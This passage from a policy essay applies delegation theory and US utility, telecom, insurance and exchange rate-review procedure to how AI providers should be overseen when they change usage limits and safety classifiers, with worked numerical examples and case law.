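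Better procedure would not give officials more expertise. Ball doubts that an agency could match the industry's salaries or buy computing power quickly enough. He prefers private auditors, licensed by the government, who would start by checking whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. He concedes that the companies would then be writing the standards, but argues that nobody else can yet write better ones. Auditors may also go easy on the companies that choose them. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators on the rigour of their reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random.

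### A ceiling on looseness

Economists study the same trade-off as a problem of delegation. A principal, here the public or a reviewer acting for it, lets a better-informed agent make a decision, even though the agent wants something slightly different. Bengt Holmström worked on this problem in 1977. Kleiner notes in *Optimal delegation* that most research since then has dealt with one decision on a single scale.

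*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) studies a principal who can choose which decisions to allow but cannot reward or fine the agent for what it decides. It finds that the best rule is to allow everything within one unbroken range if the two sides' preferences are close enough. *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013) applies the theory to trade agreements that set a maximum tariff and let governments charge less. Amador and Bagwell later extended the theory to the powers that Congress has delegated to US tariff negotiators since 1934. *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority* (Bagwell and Amador, 2019) gives general conditions under which a cap is the best rule.

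A simple model shows how a cap works. Let θ be the right looseness for some safeguard, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every value is equally likely, and only the provider knows θ. The provider prefers θ + b, where b is its bias towards looseness. If it chooses a setting y, the public loses (y − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

The reviewer's best single fixed setting is 0.5, which gives the public an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. With full discretion, the provider always chooses θ + b, so the loss is always b², or 0.040 when b = 0.2.

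Now let the reviewer set a ceiling, c, and leave the provider free below it. The provider chooses θ + b until it reaches the ceiling, which happens when θ = c − b. For higher values of θ it stays at c. The expected loss adds up the two parts:

L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − b to 1

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

Raising the ceiling slightly changes the loss at a rate of b² − (1 − c)². The best ceiling makes this rate zero, which gives c = 1 − b. Putting that value back into the formula gives the smallest expected loss:

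b²(1 − 2b) + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³

For b = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.8 and the expected loss is about 0.029, lower than with full discretion or a fixed setting. The provider reaches the ceiling whenever θ is above 0.6. The average θ in those cases is 0.8, so the ceiling is right on average, though it is too strict when θ is close to 1.

A ceiling is attractive when the provider is better informed, because the reviewer can set it by knowing the provider's bias and the range of possible settings, without knowing the right setting on a given day. The ceiling falls as the bias b grows, and at b = 0.5 it reaches 0.5 and leaves the provider no freedom. A bias in one direction calls for a limit only in that direction. Here, a minimum setting of b or less would change nothing, because the provider never wants a setting below b.

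### If the reviewer is wrong about the provider

A provider has good reason to hide its bias, so the reviewer may set the ceiling at the wrong level. The table shows the public's expected loss if the reviewer assumes a bias of 0.2 and sets the ceiling at 0.8.

| Provider's real bias | Full discretion | Fixed setting of 0.5 | Ceiling at 0.8 | Best ceiling for that bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
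| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.075 |

The ceiling does no better than full discretion if the real bias is 0.1, and slightly worse than a fixed setting if it is 0.4. A ceiling based on twice the real bias does about 0.001 worse than the best ceiling, while one based on half the real bias does about 0.013 worse. In this example, a reviewer who is unsure of the bias should therefore set the ceiling lower.

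The reviewer may also not know how likely each value of θ is. *Random Cap* (2026) examines a principal who lacks reliable information and wants the best guarantee against the worst case. With squared losses and a constant bias, the principal gets this guarantee by drawing the ceiling at random. In the version in *Delegation without Priors* (2026), every possible ceiling leaves the agent free when θ is low, and the agent goes up to the ceiling when θ is high. A regulator would struggle to defend setting a safeguard by lottery, but the result is a reason not to trust any single ceiling too much when information is poor.

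Squared losses also treat a setting that is 0.2 too loose as no worse than one that is 0.2 too strict, which is plainly wrong for a safeguard against biological weapons. If excess looseness does k times as much harm as the same amount of excess strictness, the ceiling becomes 1 − b√k. For b = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.8 when k is 1, 0.6 when k is 4, and 0.2 when k is 16. At 0.2 the provider has no freedom left, because it never wants a setting below that. A provider should therefore have much more discretion over weekly chat limits than over biology classifiers. Nobody can measure k well for disasters that have not happened, so a reviewer would have to choose it by judgement.

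The simple model also assumes that the provider gets its information free, whereas a real provider has to pay for testing. Ball and Gao (2024), in *Benefiting from bias*, study an agent who must pay to learn the facts. The best rule sets a ceiling and also forbids decisions close to the one the agent would have favoured before investigating. Such a rule might stop an AI provider from modestly loosening a safeguard, as it would have done without much thought. The provider would have to leave the safeguard nearly unchanged or learn enough to justify a bigger change. The rule would be hard to apply because the reviewer would need to know what the provider would have done by default.

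Providers often change several controls together, and a separate limit on each may keep them from using what they know. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) works through an example in which an agent makes two decisions. When the agent's bias is at least half the range of possible settings, separate limits leave it no freedom, but a limit on the total still lets it use its knowledge of which setting should be higher. For smaller biases, the best rule in the example is more complicated than a limit on the total. Under a limit on the total, a provider could raise a rate cap if it made its classifier stricter, which makes sense only if the stricter classifier offsets the extra requests.

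### When the provider gains by restricting

Providers sometimes prefer tighter access. A company short of computing capacity saves money by cutting usage limits, and one with a strong competitor may gain by withholding a model from that competitor. In the simple model, such a provider prefers θ − b. A ceiling does not restrain it, so the best rule becomes a floor at b, above which the provider is free to choose.

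A reviewer who does not know which way the provider leans can set both limits, which for a bias of 0.2 are a floor at 0.2 and a ceiling at 0.8. A provider that leans towards looseness never wants to go below 0.2, and one that leans towards strictness never wants to go above 0.8, so each limit constrains only the provider it is meant for. The expected loss is 0.029 whichever way the provider leans. With the ceiling alone, it would rise to 0.040 for a provider that leans towards strictness.

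The calculation is more complicated if the bias changes with circumstances, as it would for a company that tightens usage limits when its data centres are full and loosens them when a competitor launches a new model. *Random Cap* finds that a principal facing this kind of bias may need both upper and lower limits, and that its results for a constant bias may not apply.

For AI, a floor would be a minimum level of service, such as a guaranteed weekly allowance for subscribers. A floor creates a problem that a ceiling does not, because in an emergency like the one O'Brien and colleagues describe, the provider must be able to reduce service below it within hours.

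### Quick tightening, slower loosening

A rule could deal with this by treating tightening and loosening differently. The provider could tighten below the floor at once, but the restriction would lapse unless someone justified keeping it. The provider would have to wait for a review before loosening above the ceiling.

The main reason to treat tightening and loosening differently is that some mistakes are permanent. If a classifier lets through working instructions for a pathogen, making it stricter the next day does not take them back. Kembery and Reed urge particular caution about access that a company cannot retract, such as downloadable model weights, and the same reasoning applies to dangerous information that users have already copied. People blocked by mistake, however, can usually resume their work later. Announcing an urgent restriction in advance could also help attackers, but there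 is no benefit in delaying the announcement of a loosening.

The difference should be a starting point rather than a fixed rule. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model could lead to deaths in some industries, and a security team that loses its tools during an attack cannot make up the lost time. A hospital under attack may need safeguards loosened within the hour. A provider could approve such organisations in advance, so that it would not have to change the rule for everyone during a crisis.

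A restriction imposed quickly also needs an end date, because it can be right on the first day and become wrong without any new event. In an invented example, a reported threat has a 10% chance of being real. A real threat would do 50 units of harm a day without a restriction, while the restriction itself does users 2 units of harm a day. The odds that the threat is real halve each week that investigators fail to confirm it. At first, the restriction prevents an expected 5 units of harm a day, but after two weeks without confirmation it prevents only about 1.4, less than the harm it does to users.

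| Time since the restriction began | Chance that the threat is real | Expected harm avoided per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 5.0 | 2 |
| 1 week | 5.3% | 2.6 | 2 |
| 2 weeks | 2.7% | 1.35 | 2 |
| 3 weeks | 1.4% | 0.7 | 2 |

Keeping the restriction longer has a negative expected net benefit once the chance falls below 4%, because 4% of 50 is 2. That happens on about the tenth day. If the provider lifts the restriction then, the expected net benefit over the whole period is about 13 units. If it waits 30 days, the expected net benefit is about −10 units, which is worse than never imposing the restriction.

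The 30-day limit that the Atlantic Council proposes for government orders would therefore be too long in this example. It would be about right for a threat ten times as harmful, where the benefits of the restriction would outweigh its drawbacks until about day 34. An expiry date should depend on how harmful the threat is and how quickly testers can learn more about it. A vague promise gives users little protection. For example, when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in June, it called this a short-term step and said, according to The National, that it expected broader availability "in the coming weeks".

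The example also depends on someone looking for evidence. If a restriction blocks an attack completely, nobody will see the attack whether or not the threat was real, so a week without one is very weak evidence against the threat. The odds should halve only if testers try the reported technique in a closed environment and fail to do harm with it. Otherwise, a company could let the period expire without investigating and lift a restriction that people needed.

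Neither model accounts for the burden that changes place on users. A provider that stays below its ceiling could still change a limit every day, and a restriction that lapses on day 10 and returns on day 15 forces a business to rearrange its work twice. Kembery and Reed value published rules partly because they let people who depend on a form of access plan ahead. Ball recalls that even many libertarians in the cryptocurrency industry came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable enforcement. An expiry date also helps users plan, unless the company keeps moving it, as Anthropic did with its promotions in the summer of 2026.

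## How regulators handle a proposed price change

US electricity companies have had limited discretion over their wholesale prices since 1935. A company may propose a new price at any time, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can delay it and later order a partial refund. FERC, which replaced the Federal Power Commission in 1977, oversees wholesale sales and transmission between states, while state commissions oversee most of the prices that households pay.

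Electricity companies, like AI providers, know more about their business than the people who check their decisions. Most steps in the procedure for reviewing a proposed electricity price change could therefore be adapted to usage limits or access tiers, though some would work badly there.

### Filing and notice

Section 205 of the Federal Power Act, which FindLaw reproduces, requires rates to be "just and reasonable" and forbids undue preference between customers. A utility that wants to change a rate must file a new schedule with FERC and keep it open to the public. The schedule must plainly state the change and when it will take effect. The utility must give 60 days' notice before the change, unless FERC allows a shorter period for good cause.

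The same duty applies when a utility changes a "classification" or a "service". An access tier classifies customers, so under a similar rule an AI provider would have to file before it moved a group of users to a stricter tier. It would also have to file before cutting a usage limit, because a cut raises the price of each unit of use. For example, when lower permanent limits replaced Claude Code's summer promotion in September 2026, bills stayed the same but each unit became 20% more expensive.

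A 60-day notice period is long for AI. One that began when Fable 5 launched on 9 June would still have been running on 7 August, when Anthropic loosened the model's biology safeguards. If Anthropic had been required to give 60 days' notice of that change, starting that day, people asking about their symptoms would have kept falling back to a weaker model until October.

Publishing the exact details of a classifier would also help people trying to get past it. Published electricity prices let customers check their bills without creating a similar risk, since nobody can use a price to attack the grid. An AI provider could file the classifier details confidentially and publish a summary, but outsiders would then have less to check.

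If FERC does nothing during the 60 days, the new rate takes effect. It also takes effect if the commissioners split two to two or lack a quorum, but each commissioner must then explain their view in writing, and opponents can challenge the result as if FERC had approved the rate. Letting a rate take effect does not mean FERC has found it just and reasonable, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Morgan Stanley Capital Group Inc. v. Public Utility District No. 1* (2008).

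Treating silence as approval stops an overworked regulator from freezing prices, but under the same rule an overworked AI reviewer would let every loosened safeguard through. For changes that could help someone do serious harm, treating silence as refusal would be safer, although the reviewer could then block a good change by ignoring it.

### Suspension and refund

When FERC doubts a new rate, it can hold a hearing and delay the rate's start by up to five months, but it must give the utility written reasons for the delay. If FERC has not decided when the delay ends, the utility may start charging the new rate. FERC can order the utility to record who pays the increase and, after the hearing, to refund with interest whatever part was unjustified. The utility has to prove that an increase is just and reasonable.

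In the table's invented example, a utility sells a town 10,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a month at $50 each and wants to charge $60. The example follows the Act's time limits.

| Date | What happens | Price per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The utility files the new rate | $50 |
| 28 April 2027 | FERC suspends it for five months | $50 |
| 1 May 2027 | The rate would have started | $50 |
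| 1 October 2027 | The rate takes effect, subject to refund | $60 |
| 1 June 2028 | FERC decides that $54 is justified | $54 |

Between October and the end of May, the town buys 80,000 megawatt-hours and pays $6 too much for each, so the utility owes it $480,000 plus interest. During the suspension, however, the town pays $4 less per megawatt-hour than the price FERC eventually approves, and the utility cannot recover the $200,000 difference.

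FERC can also suspend a rate for just 24 hours, after which the seller collects it subject to refund (FERC, 2020). In the example, a one-day suspension would leave the utility owing the town about $780,000 by June 2028. Without a suspension, the town would overpay by about the same amount but get no refund under section 205, because that section lets FERC order refunds only if it has suspended the rate.

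The length of a suspension still matters to customers. In 1982, FERC suspended part of a Southern California Edison increase for one day and preserved the right to a refund. Several cities that bought power from Edison argued for the full five-month suspension, according to *Cities of Anaheim v. FERC*, published by OpenJurist. A longer suspension would have delayed the higher price, even if FERC later found the increase justified.

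In a recent case, FERC used nearly all the time the law allows. PJM, which runs the electricity grid across all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, filed a plan on 31 July 2026 to buy new generating capacity, largely because of demand from data centres. FERC answered on 29 September, the 60th day, and suspended the plan until 28 February 2027. The National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) reports that FERC found the plan's price cap reasonable but wanted more evidence on three other points, including how PJM would divide the cost among local areas. A reviewer of AI safeguards could split a proposal similarly, for example by accepting a looser classifier for questions about symptoms while examining the part that covers virology.

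Seitzinger (2001), in *Authority of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to Fix Electricity Rates*, quotes a court that called refunds "a necessary compromise to accommodate delays in the approval process". The compromise works because a utility can return money, and it would work fairly well for a cut to a usage limit. If a reviewer found that a provider had wrongly reduced the allowance on a $200 monthly plan by a sixth, the provider could repay about $33 for each affected month. That would not help a programmer who had missed a deadline, but it would refund her for the usage she had paid for and not received.

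A refund cannot undo misuse, and the people harmed may not be the provider's customers, so a one-day suspension would protect almost nobody. A reviewer of safeguards would have to do most of its work before the change took effect, or limit the change to a small group of users at first.

FERC's order to keep accounts may be more useful than the refund. An AI provider that loosened a classifier could keep the old version running in the background and record which requests it would have blocked. A reviewer could then sample those requests to see what the new classifier was letting through. The review would not undo any harm, but it could reveal a mistake within days. It would be harder with customers who do not let the provider store their data.

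### Rates already in force

FERC has to suspend a rate before it takes effect. In the D.C. Circuit case *Indiana & Michigan Electric Company v. Federal Power Commission* (1974), the regulator missed that deadline. Indiana & Michigan filed a rate increase on 13 June 1972. The Federal Power Act required only 30 days' notice, but the commission's regulations required cost data 60 days in advance, so the commission treated 13 August as the earliest possible start. It suspended the rate for five months on 11 August, after the 30 days had passed.

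The court held that a utility had to wait no longer than the notice period unless there was a valid suspension. The rate had lawfully taken effect on 14 July, so the suspension came four weeks too late and was void.

The company's customers, many of them town utilities and rural cooperatives, had relied on the suspension and had not raised their own prices, and the law did not let them raise prices retroactively. The municipal customers faced an estimated $2.6 million in back payments for six months, including about $470,000 for Fort Wayne.

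On rehearing, the court kept its view of the law but adjusted the remedy to make it fairer. It barred the company from collecting the increase for the first five months and let the commission order refunds of later payments. Congress extended the notice period to 60 days in 1978, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Rates and charges; schedules; suspension of new rates; automatic adjustment clauses*.

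Many of the AI changes of 2025 and 2026 took effect on or before the day the provider announced them, so a reviewer with FERC's powers could not have suspended them. Businesses that build products on a provider's API are in much the same position as Fort Wayne, since they base their own prices and promises on the limits they expect. But because refunds cannot undo misuse, an AI reviewer would need a power that FERC lacks under section 205, the power to order the provider to restore the old setting while the reviewer investigates a change already in force.

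FERC can still change a rate that has taken effect, but only under section 206, which covers customer complaints and investigations that FERC opens itself. Under *16 USC 824e*, FERC or the complainant has to prove that the rate is unlawful. FERC also needs evidence for any rate it sets instead.

Customers could not get refunds under section 206 in 1974, but now they can, within limits. FERC sets the date refunds start from, which can be no earlier than the complaint and no later than five months after it. Refunds cover at most 15 months from that date, unless the case takes longer mainly because the utility delayed it. If FERC has not decided within 180 days, it has to explain why and estimate when it will.

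Suppose FERC had let the town's $60 rate take effect on 1 May 2027 without a suspension, and the town complained on 1 January 2028. FERC starts the refund period that day but takes two years to decide that the price should have been $54. The town gets back the $900,000 it overpaid in the first 15 months of the refund period. It doesn't get back the $540,000 it overpaid in the remaining nine months, or the $480,000 it overpaid in the eight months before it complained.

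People who object to an AI provider's change today are in a position like the town's, but with fewer rights. The change is usually already in force, and they have to show what is wrong with it without the provider's data. A security firm may suspect that a new classifier lets attackers through, but it cannot see how many harmful requests the classifier misses. If the burden of proof worked as it does in section 205, the provider would have to produce its tests. This part of the procedure looks easier to copy than most because it requires no refunds or cost calculation.

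Complaints, however, would be a poor way to find unsafe changes. Electricity customers complain about high prices because they pay them, but most customers of an AI provider would welcome a looser safeguard, and the people endangered by the change may never hear of it. A reviewer would have to open most cases about unsafe changes without waiting for a complaint.

### What "just and reasonable" means

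Congress never defined "just and reasonable". The leading case on the phrase is *FPC v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), which the U.S. Supreme Court decided under the Natural Gas Act, a law with very similar wording. Cleveland and Akron had complained in 1938 about the prices Hope charged. The Federal Power Commission estimated the capital Hope had in its interstate business, called the rate base, and allowed the company to earn 6.5% on it.

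| Step in the commission's calculation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of the plant | $51,957,416 |
| Minus wear and depletion | $22,328,016 |
| Plus future additions | $1,392,021 |
| Plus useful land not yet in operation | $566,105 |
| Plus working capital | $2,125,000 |
| Rate base | $33,712,526 |
| Allowed return at 6.5% | $2,191,314 |
| Income at existing prices | $5,801,171 |
| Reduction ordered | $3,609,857 |

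Hope argued for a return of at least 8% on a rate base of $66 million, which it calculated from the cost of rebuilding its system. That would have given it about $5.3 million a year, nearly as much as it was already earning. Most of the dispute therefore depended on the method of calculating the rate base.

The court held that "it is the result reached, not the method employed, which is controlling", a rule now known as the end-result test. A reasonable result balances the interests of investors and consumers. The company should be able to operate, stay financially sound and attract capital. Anyone who challenges the commission's order has to make a convincing case that its consequences are unreasonable.

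More than one price can pass this test. Courts call the range of lawful prices the zone of reasonableness. A price below the zone denies investors a fair return, and one above it exploits customers. When a utility files a price within the zone, FERC generally has to accept it, even if FERC would have chosen a different one. The company is therefore free to choose a price within the zone, just as it could choose between the floor and ceiling in the simple model of delegation.

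Regulators can estimate where the zone lies because they start from a cost base, but usage limits have no equivalent starting point. A reviewer could work out what it costs to serve a subscriber, but a provider short of computing power has to ration it, and the cost of a token does not determine how much a programmer should get compared with a student. Costs would be even less useful for deciding how strict a classifier should be, because most of the harm from setting it too loosely falls on outsiders and does not appear in the provider's accounts.

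The end-result test is easier to transfer. A reviewer could let the provider design its own classifier and look at how many harmful requests the classifier misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. The reviewer would then have to weigh these two kinds of error against each other. The commission in *Hope* could compare investors' gains with consumers' costs in dollars, but nobody has a common unit for comparing a student's blocked homework question with a small increase in the chance of an epidemic.

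*Hope* also does not support deferring to a provider's own judgement, because the court deferred to a public commission that had held hearings and examined the company's books.

### Negotiated contracts

FERC is much more reluctant to change a price that a buyer and seller negotiated. In two 1956 cases, known together as *Mobile-Sierra*, the Supreme Court held that a utility cannot escape a contract by filing a higher rate. A bad bargain is not enough to justify changing the price, but FERC can change it if it harms the public interest, for example by making the utility unable to continue its service or by shifting an excessive burden onto other customers.

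In *Morgan Stanley*, the Supreme Court applied the same test to buyers seeking to change a contract. Electricity prices rose sharply in the western United States in 2000 and 2001, and several utilities signed long-term contracts at prices that were very high by historical standards. They later asked FERC to change them. A lower court would have let FERC do so if the prices fell outside a zone of reasonableness. The Supreme Court decided that this standard protected contracts too weakly, and allowed changes only if the contracts seriously harmed the public interest.

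The buyers still won another hearing. FERC had considered what consumers paid when the contracts began but not the burden in later years. It had also left unclear whether the sellers had manipulated the market, and the court does not protect a contract that results from manipulation.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission’s Authority to Amend Rate Agreements* (2008) quotes an earlier decision that called this standard "practically insurmountable". The main argument for the standard is that large companies with similar bargaining power can usually look after themselves. The parties can agree to a weaker test, or let the seller replace the contract price by filing a new one.

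OpenAI's contract with Cursor was probably closest to the agreements *Mobile-Sierra* protects, and its notice clause gave Cursor far more time than ordinary subscribers usually get. Consumer subscribers cannot negotiate, and their terms typically let the provider change limits when it wants. A strict *Mobile-Sierra* rule for AI would therefore give the most protection to customers like Cursor, who need it least.

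It would also need a wide exception for safety, because a provider and a customer might both be happy with relaxed safeguards that endanger other people. Under the public-interest test, a reviewer would at least consider people outside the contract, but it might act too late if it had to wait for "unequivocal public necessity", a phrase the court used for overriding contracts.

### Charging only the filed rate

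Under the filed-rate doctrine, a regulated utility may charge only the rate it has filed and may change that rate only for the future. The doctrine prevents secret discounts and surprise bills, but it can also leave past mistakes uncorrected.

PJM discovered such a mistake in 2022, after bidding had closed in an auction for generating capacity. It had overestimated how much capacity one area needed, which would have cost customers more than $100 million. FERC let PJM correct the rule before it finished the auction, but a federal appeals court overturned that approval in 2024. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Finds FERC Erred In Declining To Consider Section 206 Relief* (2026) quotes the court as calling the doctrine "unbending regardless of where the equities lie". In January 2026, a different appeals court held that section 206 is an exception to the doctrine and told FERC to consider whether customers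 should get relief under it.

An equivalent rule for AI would let a provider enforce only the limits and tiers it has published. Anthropic would have had to announce the change before making Claude's allowance run out faster at peak hours in March 2026. OpenAI would have had trouble telling Daybreak Blue members who lost access through OpenAI's own error to reapply under its current requirements. It could have changed the requirements for the future, but the published ones would have applied until it did.

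Safeguards would need an exception, so that a provider could block a dangerous jailbreak without waiting for a notice period to end.

### Telecoms tariffs

Telephone companies in the United States can change some prices much faster. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can normally require up to 120 days' notice of a new tariff, a published schedule of charges and terms. Since 1996, the Communications Act has also allowed local telephone companies to use a streamlined filing, under which a price cut takes effect after seven days and an increase after 15. The FCC also applies the 15-day period to changes in terms and conditions.

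A streamlined tariff becomes "deemed lawful" unless the FCC acts before the notice period ends. The FCC's *Implementation of Section 402(b)(1)(a) of the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (1997) interpreted the phrase to mean that the tariff is lawful from the day it takes effect. The FCC can still change the tariff later, but it cannot order refunds of charges already paid under it. So when the FCC has doubts about a tariff, it typically suspends it for one day and investigates, which keeps refunds possible. It then has five months from the effective date to finish the investigation, whereas section 205 only requires FERC to decide as speedily as possible.

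Playter (2013), in *Catch Me If You Can*, criticises the protection given to "deemed lawful" tariffs, using the example of traffic pumping. Long-distance companies pay a local telephone company for the calls it connects, so some local companies partnered with conference-calling services to attract more calls and collect more fees. Even if regulators later found the practice unlawful, a company with a "deemed lawful" tariff could claim it did not have to refund the fees. Playter calls this a potential legal absurdity.

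The streamlined procedure has advantages for ordinary usage limits. Fifteen days' notice of a cut would give subscribers time to rearrange their work or cancel, and a short deadline would keep the reviewer from delaying routine changes. Subscribers had 16 days' notice of Claude Code's new limits in September 2026, so a provider can evidently give that much notice.

It would be a mistake for a regulator to apply the shorter period for price cuts to looser safeguards. A cheaper telephone call benefits the customer and rarely hurts anyone else, so it needs little checking, but a looser safeguard may harm outsiders and should get the longer review. "Deemed lawful" status would add to the problem if it protected the provider from liability for harm that occurred before the reviewer noticed a flaw. Few reviewers could test a new biology classifier properly in 15 days, and a provider would gain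 by filing when they were busy.

The FCC and FERC have dropped much of this procedure where they think competition protects customers. In 2000, the FCC made long-distance companies without market dominance cancel their domestic tariffs. FERC lets electricity sellers negotiate prices freely if they can show that they lack market power or have adequately dealt with it. According to *Morgan Stanley*, these sellers had to report their contracts every quarter and show every four months that they still qualified.

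A similar exemption could let AI providers change weekly limits without filing each change, at least where customers can switch as easily as Cursor could have. Competition doesn't protect against unsafe changes in the same way, because customers who dislike a strict safeguard can move to a provider with a looser one.

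## Price bands, automatic formulas and emergency changes

A rate case takes months, but an electricity company's fuel costs can change in a week, so regulators let companies make some changes without a prior hearing. Each change must follow an approved formula, stay within a set size or respond to an emergency. AI providers change their limits too often for a hearing on each change, so these shortcuts may suit them better than a full rate case.

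### Fuel clauses and formula rates

The U.S. Code defines an automatic adjustment clause as a part of a rate schedule that raises or lowers rates, without a prior hearing, as the utility's costs rise or fall. The most familiar kind covers fuel. Suppose a utility's ordinary price includes $30 for the fuel used to generate each megawatt-hour. If that fuel costs $36 next month, the clause adds $6 to the price, and if it costs $27, the clause subtracts $3.

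FERC must review these clauses thoroughly at least every four years. It checks whether they give utilities a reason to use resources efficiently, and whether they cover only costs that fluctuate and can't be determined precisely in a rate case beforehand. Fuel costs usually meet this second requirement, but office rent does not. At least every two years, FERC must also examine how each utility uses its clauses, since a utility that passes its whole fuel bill on to customers has little reason to look for a cheaper supplier. After offering a hearing, FERC can order a utility to change a clause or stop a wasteful practice.

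Regulators can also make a utility bear costs it incurred imprudently. They usually ask what a reasonable manager would have done with the information available at the time, so a purchase does not become imprudent just because prices later fell. If the utility in the example paid $36 after ignoring a firm offer of equally good fuel at $33, it overcharged customers by $3 per megawatt-hour. If it sold 10,000 megawatt-hours a month, a regulator could order it to return $30,000 for each month.

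Many US transmission companies have a formula rate, which applies the same method to most of their costs. FERC approves the equation, and each year the company enters its latest costs and recalculates its price without a new rate case. A company that uses forecasts later corrects for the difference between forecast and actual costs. Customers can dispute the figures, but in 2012 FERC began investigating the procedures of transmission owners in the Midwest because it was concerned that customers had too little information to challenge the annual updates.

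### Price caps

When the British government privatised British Telecom in 1984, it limited the company's price increases with a formula called RPI − X. RPI is the retail price index, a measure of inflation, and X is the yearly efficiency gain the regulator expects. British Telecom's first X was 3, so its average price for regulated services had to fall by 3% a year after inflation.

Unlike a fuel clause, which adjusts prices as the company's own costs change, a price cap does not reflect those costs until the regulator resets it, typically after several years. A company that cuts its costs before the reset keeps the savings until then.

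Suppose inflation is 5% and X is 3%, so the average price may rise by 2% this year. A telephone company earns 60% of its revenue from line rental and 40% from calls. If it raises line rental by 6%, it must cut the price of calls by at least 4%:

(0.6 × 6%) + (0.4 × −4%) = 3.6% − 1.6% = 2%

The company can choose the mix, but customers who rarely make calls pay almost 6% more. It can also save money by letting service get worse, so regulators often combine a price cap with service standards.

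A cap on the price of an AI subscription would have the same weakness, because the provider could keep the price and halve the weekly limit. A cap on the price of each unit of use would prevent that, but the provider could still send more requests to a weaker model. X would also be very hard to set. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as Fable 5 at a third of the cost. An X of 3 would barely constrain prices when costs fall that fast, but an X of 60 could ruin a provider whose costs stopped falling.

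### Insurance bands

US states use several systems for reviewing insurance rates. Under prior approval, an insurer needs the regulator's approval before charging a new rate. Under file and use, it can charge the rate as soon as it files it. Under use and file, it can charge the rate first and file it within a set number of days. The regulator can still reject the rate later under the last two systems.

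Flex rating lets an insurer make small rate changes without approval but requires approval for larger ones. New York, for example, has let car insurers raise or lower their average rate by up to 5% over 12 months without prior approval.

A band like this can allow larger increases than it seems to. An insurer that raises its average rate by 5% every year will charge about 28% more after five years. A small average increase can also include large increases for a few customers. If all customers pay the same premium, an insurer could raise it by 50% for a tenth of them and leave the rest unchanged, and the average would rise by only 5%.

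California is much stricter. In 1988 its voters passed Proposition 103, which requires insurers to get approval before changing rates and to prove that the change is justified. The current statute, which FindLaw reproduces, forbids rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. It therefore limits how low rates can go as well as how high, since an insurer that charges too little may be unable to pay claims.

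The insurance commissioner must tell the public about each application. If the commissioner gives notice on 1 March, consumers have until 15 April to request a hearing, and without a hearing the rate normally counts as approved on 30 April. The commissioner can refuse a request but must explain the refusal in writing, and cannot refuse a timely request if the change exceeds 7% for personal insurance or 15% for commercial insurance. Insurers have often asked for 6.9%, just below the threshold for personal insurance.

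An application also counts as approved 180 days after the commissioner receives it, unless the commissioner has rejected it after a hearing or one of several exceptions applies. If a hearing starts within the 180 days, for example, the commissioner has at least 60 days after the record closes to decide.

The statute also forbids the commissioner from considering the level of competition. Federal regulators, by contrast, exempt telephone and electricity companies in competitive markets. California's approach has some merit for AI safeguards, because a reviewer who had to ignore competition could not accept a looser biology classifier on the ground that a competitor's was even looser. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows roughly that justification under certain conditions.

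### Exchange rules and fees

US futures exchanges, where traders buy and sell contracts for later delivery, write many of their own rules. According to the Federal Register's *Provisions Common to Registered Entities* (2024), they typically certify new rules themselves instead of asking the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for approval.

Under the eCFR's *Self-certification of rules*, the exchange sends the rule to the CFTC at least ten business days before it takes effect, posts a copy online and certifies that the rule is lawful. It must also describe any substantive objections from its board, committees, members or traders that it did not act on. A similar requirement for AI providers would be useful and take little work. If a provider's own safety staff had opposed loosening a classifier, the reviewer would learn of it from the filing rather than from a leak.

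The CFTC can stay a rule for 90 days if the rule raises new or complex issues, comes with a poor explanation or may be unlawful. It has to take public comments for 30 of those days. The rule takes effect at the end of the stay unless the CFTC objects. After an objection, the exchange will have trouble certifying the same rule again, because the objection is presumptive evidence that the exchange cannot truthfully do so.

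The procedure depends on how much a change could affect traders. An exchange can change most fees of less than $1 per contract without telling the CFTC, if it keeps records. But it cannot certify for itself a material change to certain agricultural contracts while traders hold positions for the affected delivery month. Those traders committed their money under the old terms, like someone who has paid for a year of an AI plan.

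In an emergency, an exchange can put a rule into effect at once. It must file the rule with the CFTC beforehand if practicable, or otherwise as soon as possible afterwards, within 24 hours at most. The CFTC's definition of an emergency is broad and depends largely on the exchange's own opinion that something threatens orderly trading and needs immediate action. The CFTC can later stay the rule, but the rule does not lapse on a fixed date.

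US stock exchanges have similar freedom to change fees. A fee change takes effect as soon as the exchange files it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then has 60 days in which it can suspend the change. If it does, it must start proceedings to approve or reject the fee. An exchange can use this procedure to bring back a suspended fee. In 2018, the SEC suspended connection fees at BOX, an options exchange. BOX then filed similar fees, which also took effect immediately. The SEC rejected them in March 2019.

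### The nickel crisis of March 2022

The courts have closely examined the emergency power of the London Metal Exchange (LME), a private company that runs the world's main market for industrial metals and regulates the trading there. On 8 March 2022 it stopped trading in nickel and cancelled the day's trades, which were worth about $12 billion according to the High Court's *R Elliott Associates LP Ors. v. The London Metal Exchange Anor* (2023).

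Most of the trades were promises to deliver nickel in three months. A sister company, LME Clear, stands between buyers and sellers and collects deposits, called margin, in case one of them cannot pay. When prices move sharply, it demands more margin, sometimes within the hour.

Nickel had already risen by 69% on 7 March, to about $48,000 a tonne. The LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, considered that rise rational because Russia, an important supplier, had just invaded Ukraine. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Elliott Associates) v London Metal Exchange* (2024) records what happened the next morning.

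| Time on 8 March | Event |
|---|---|
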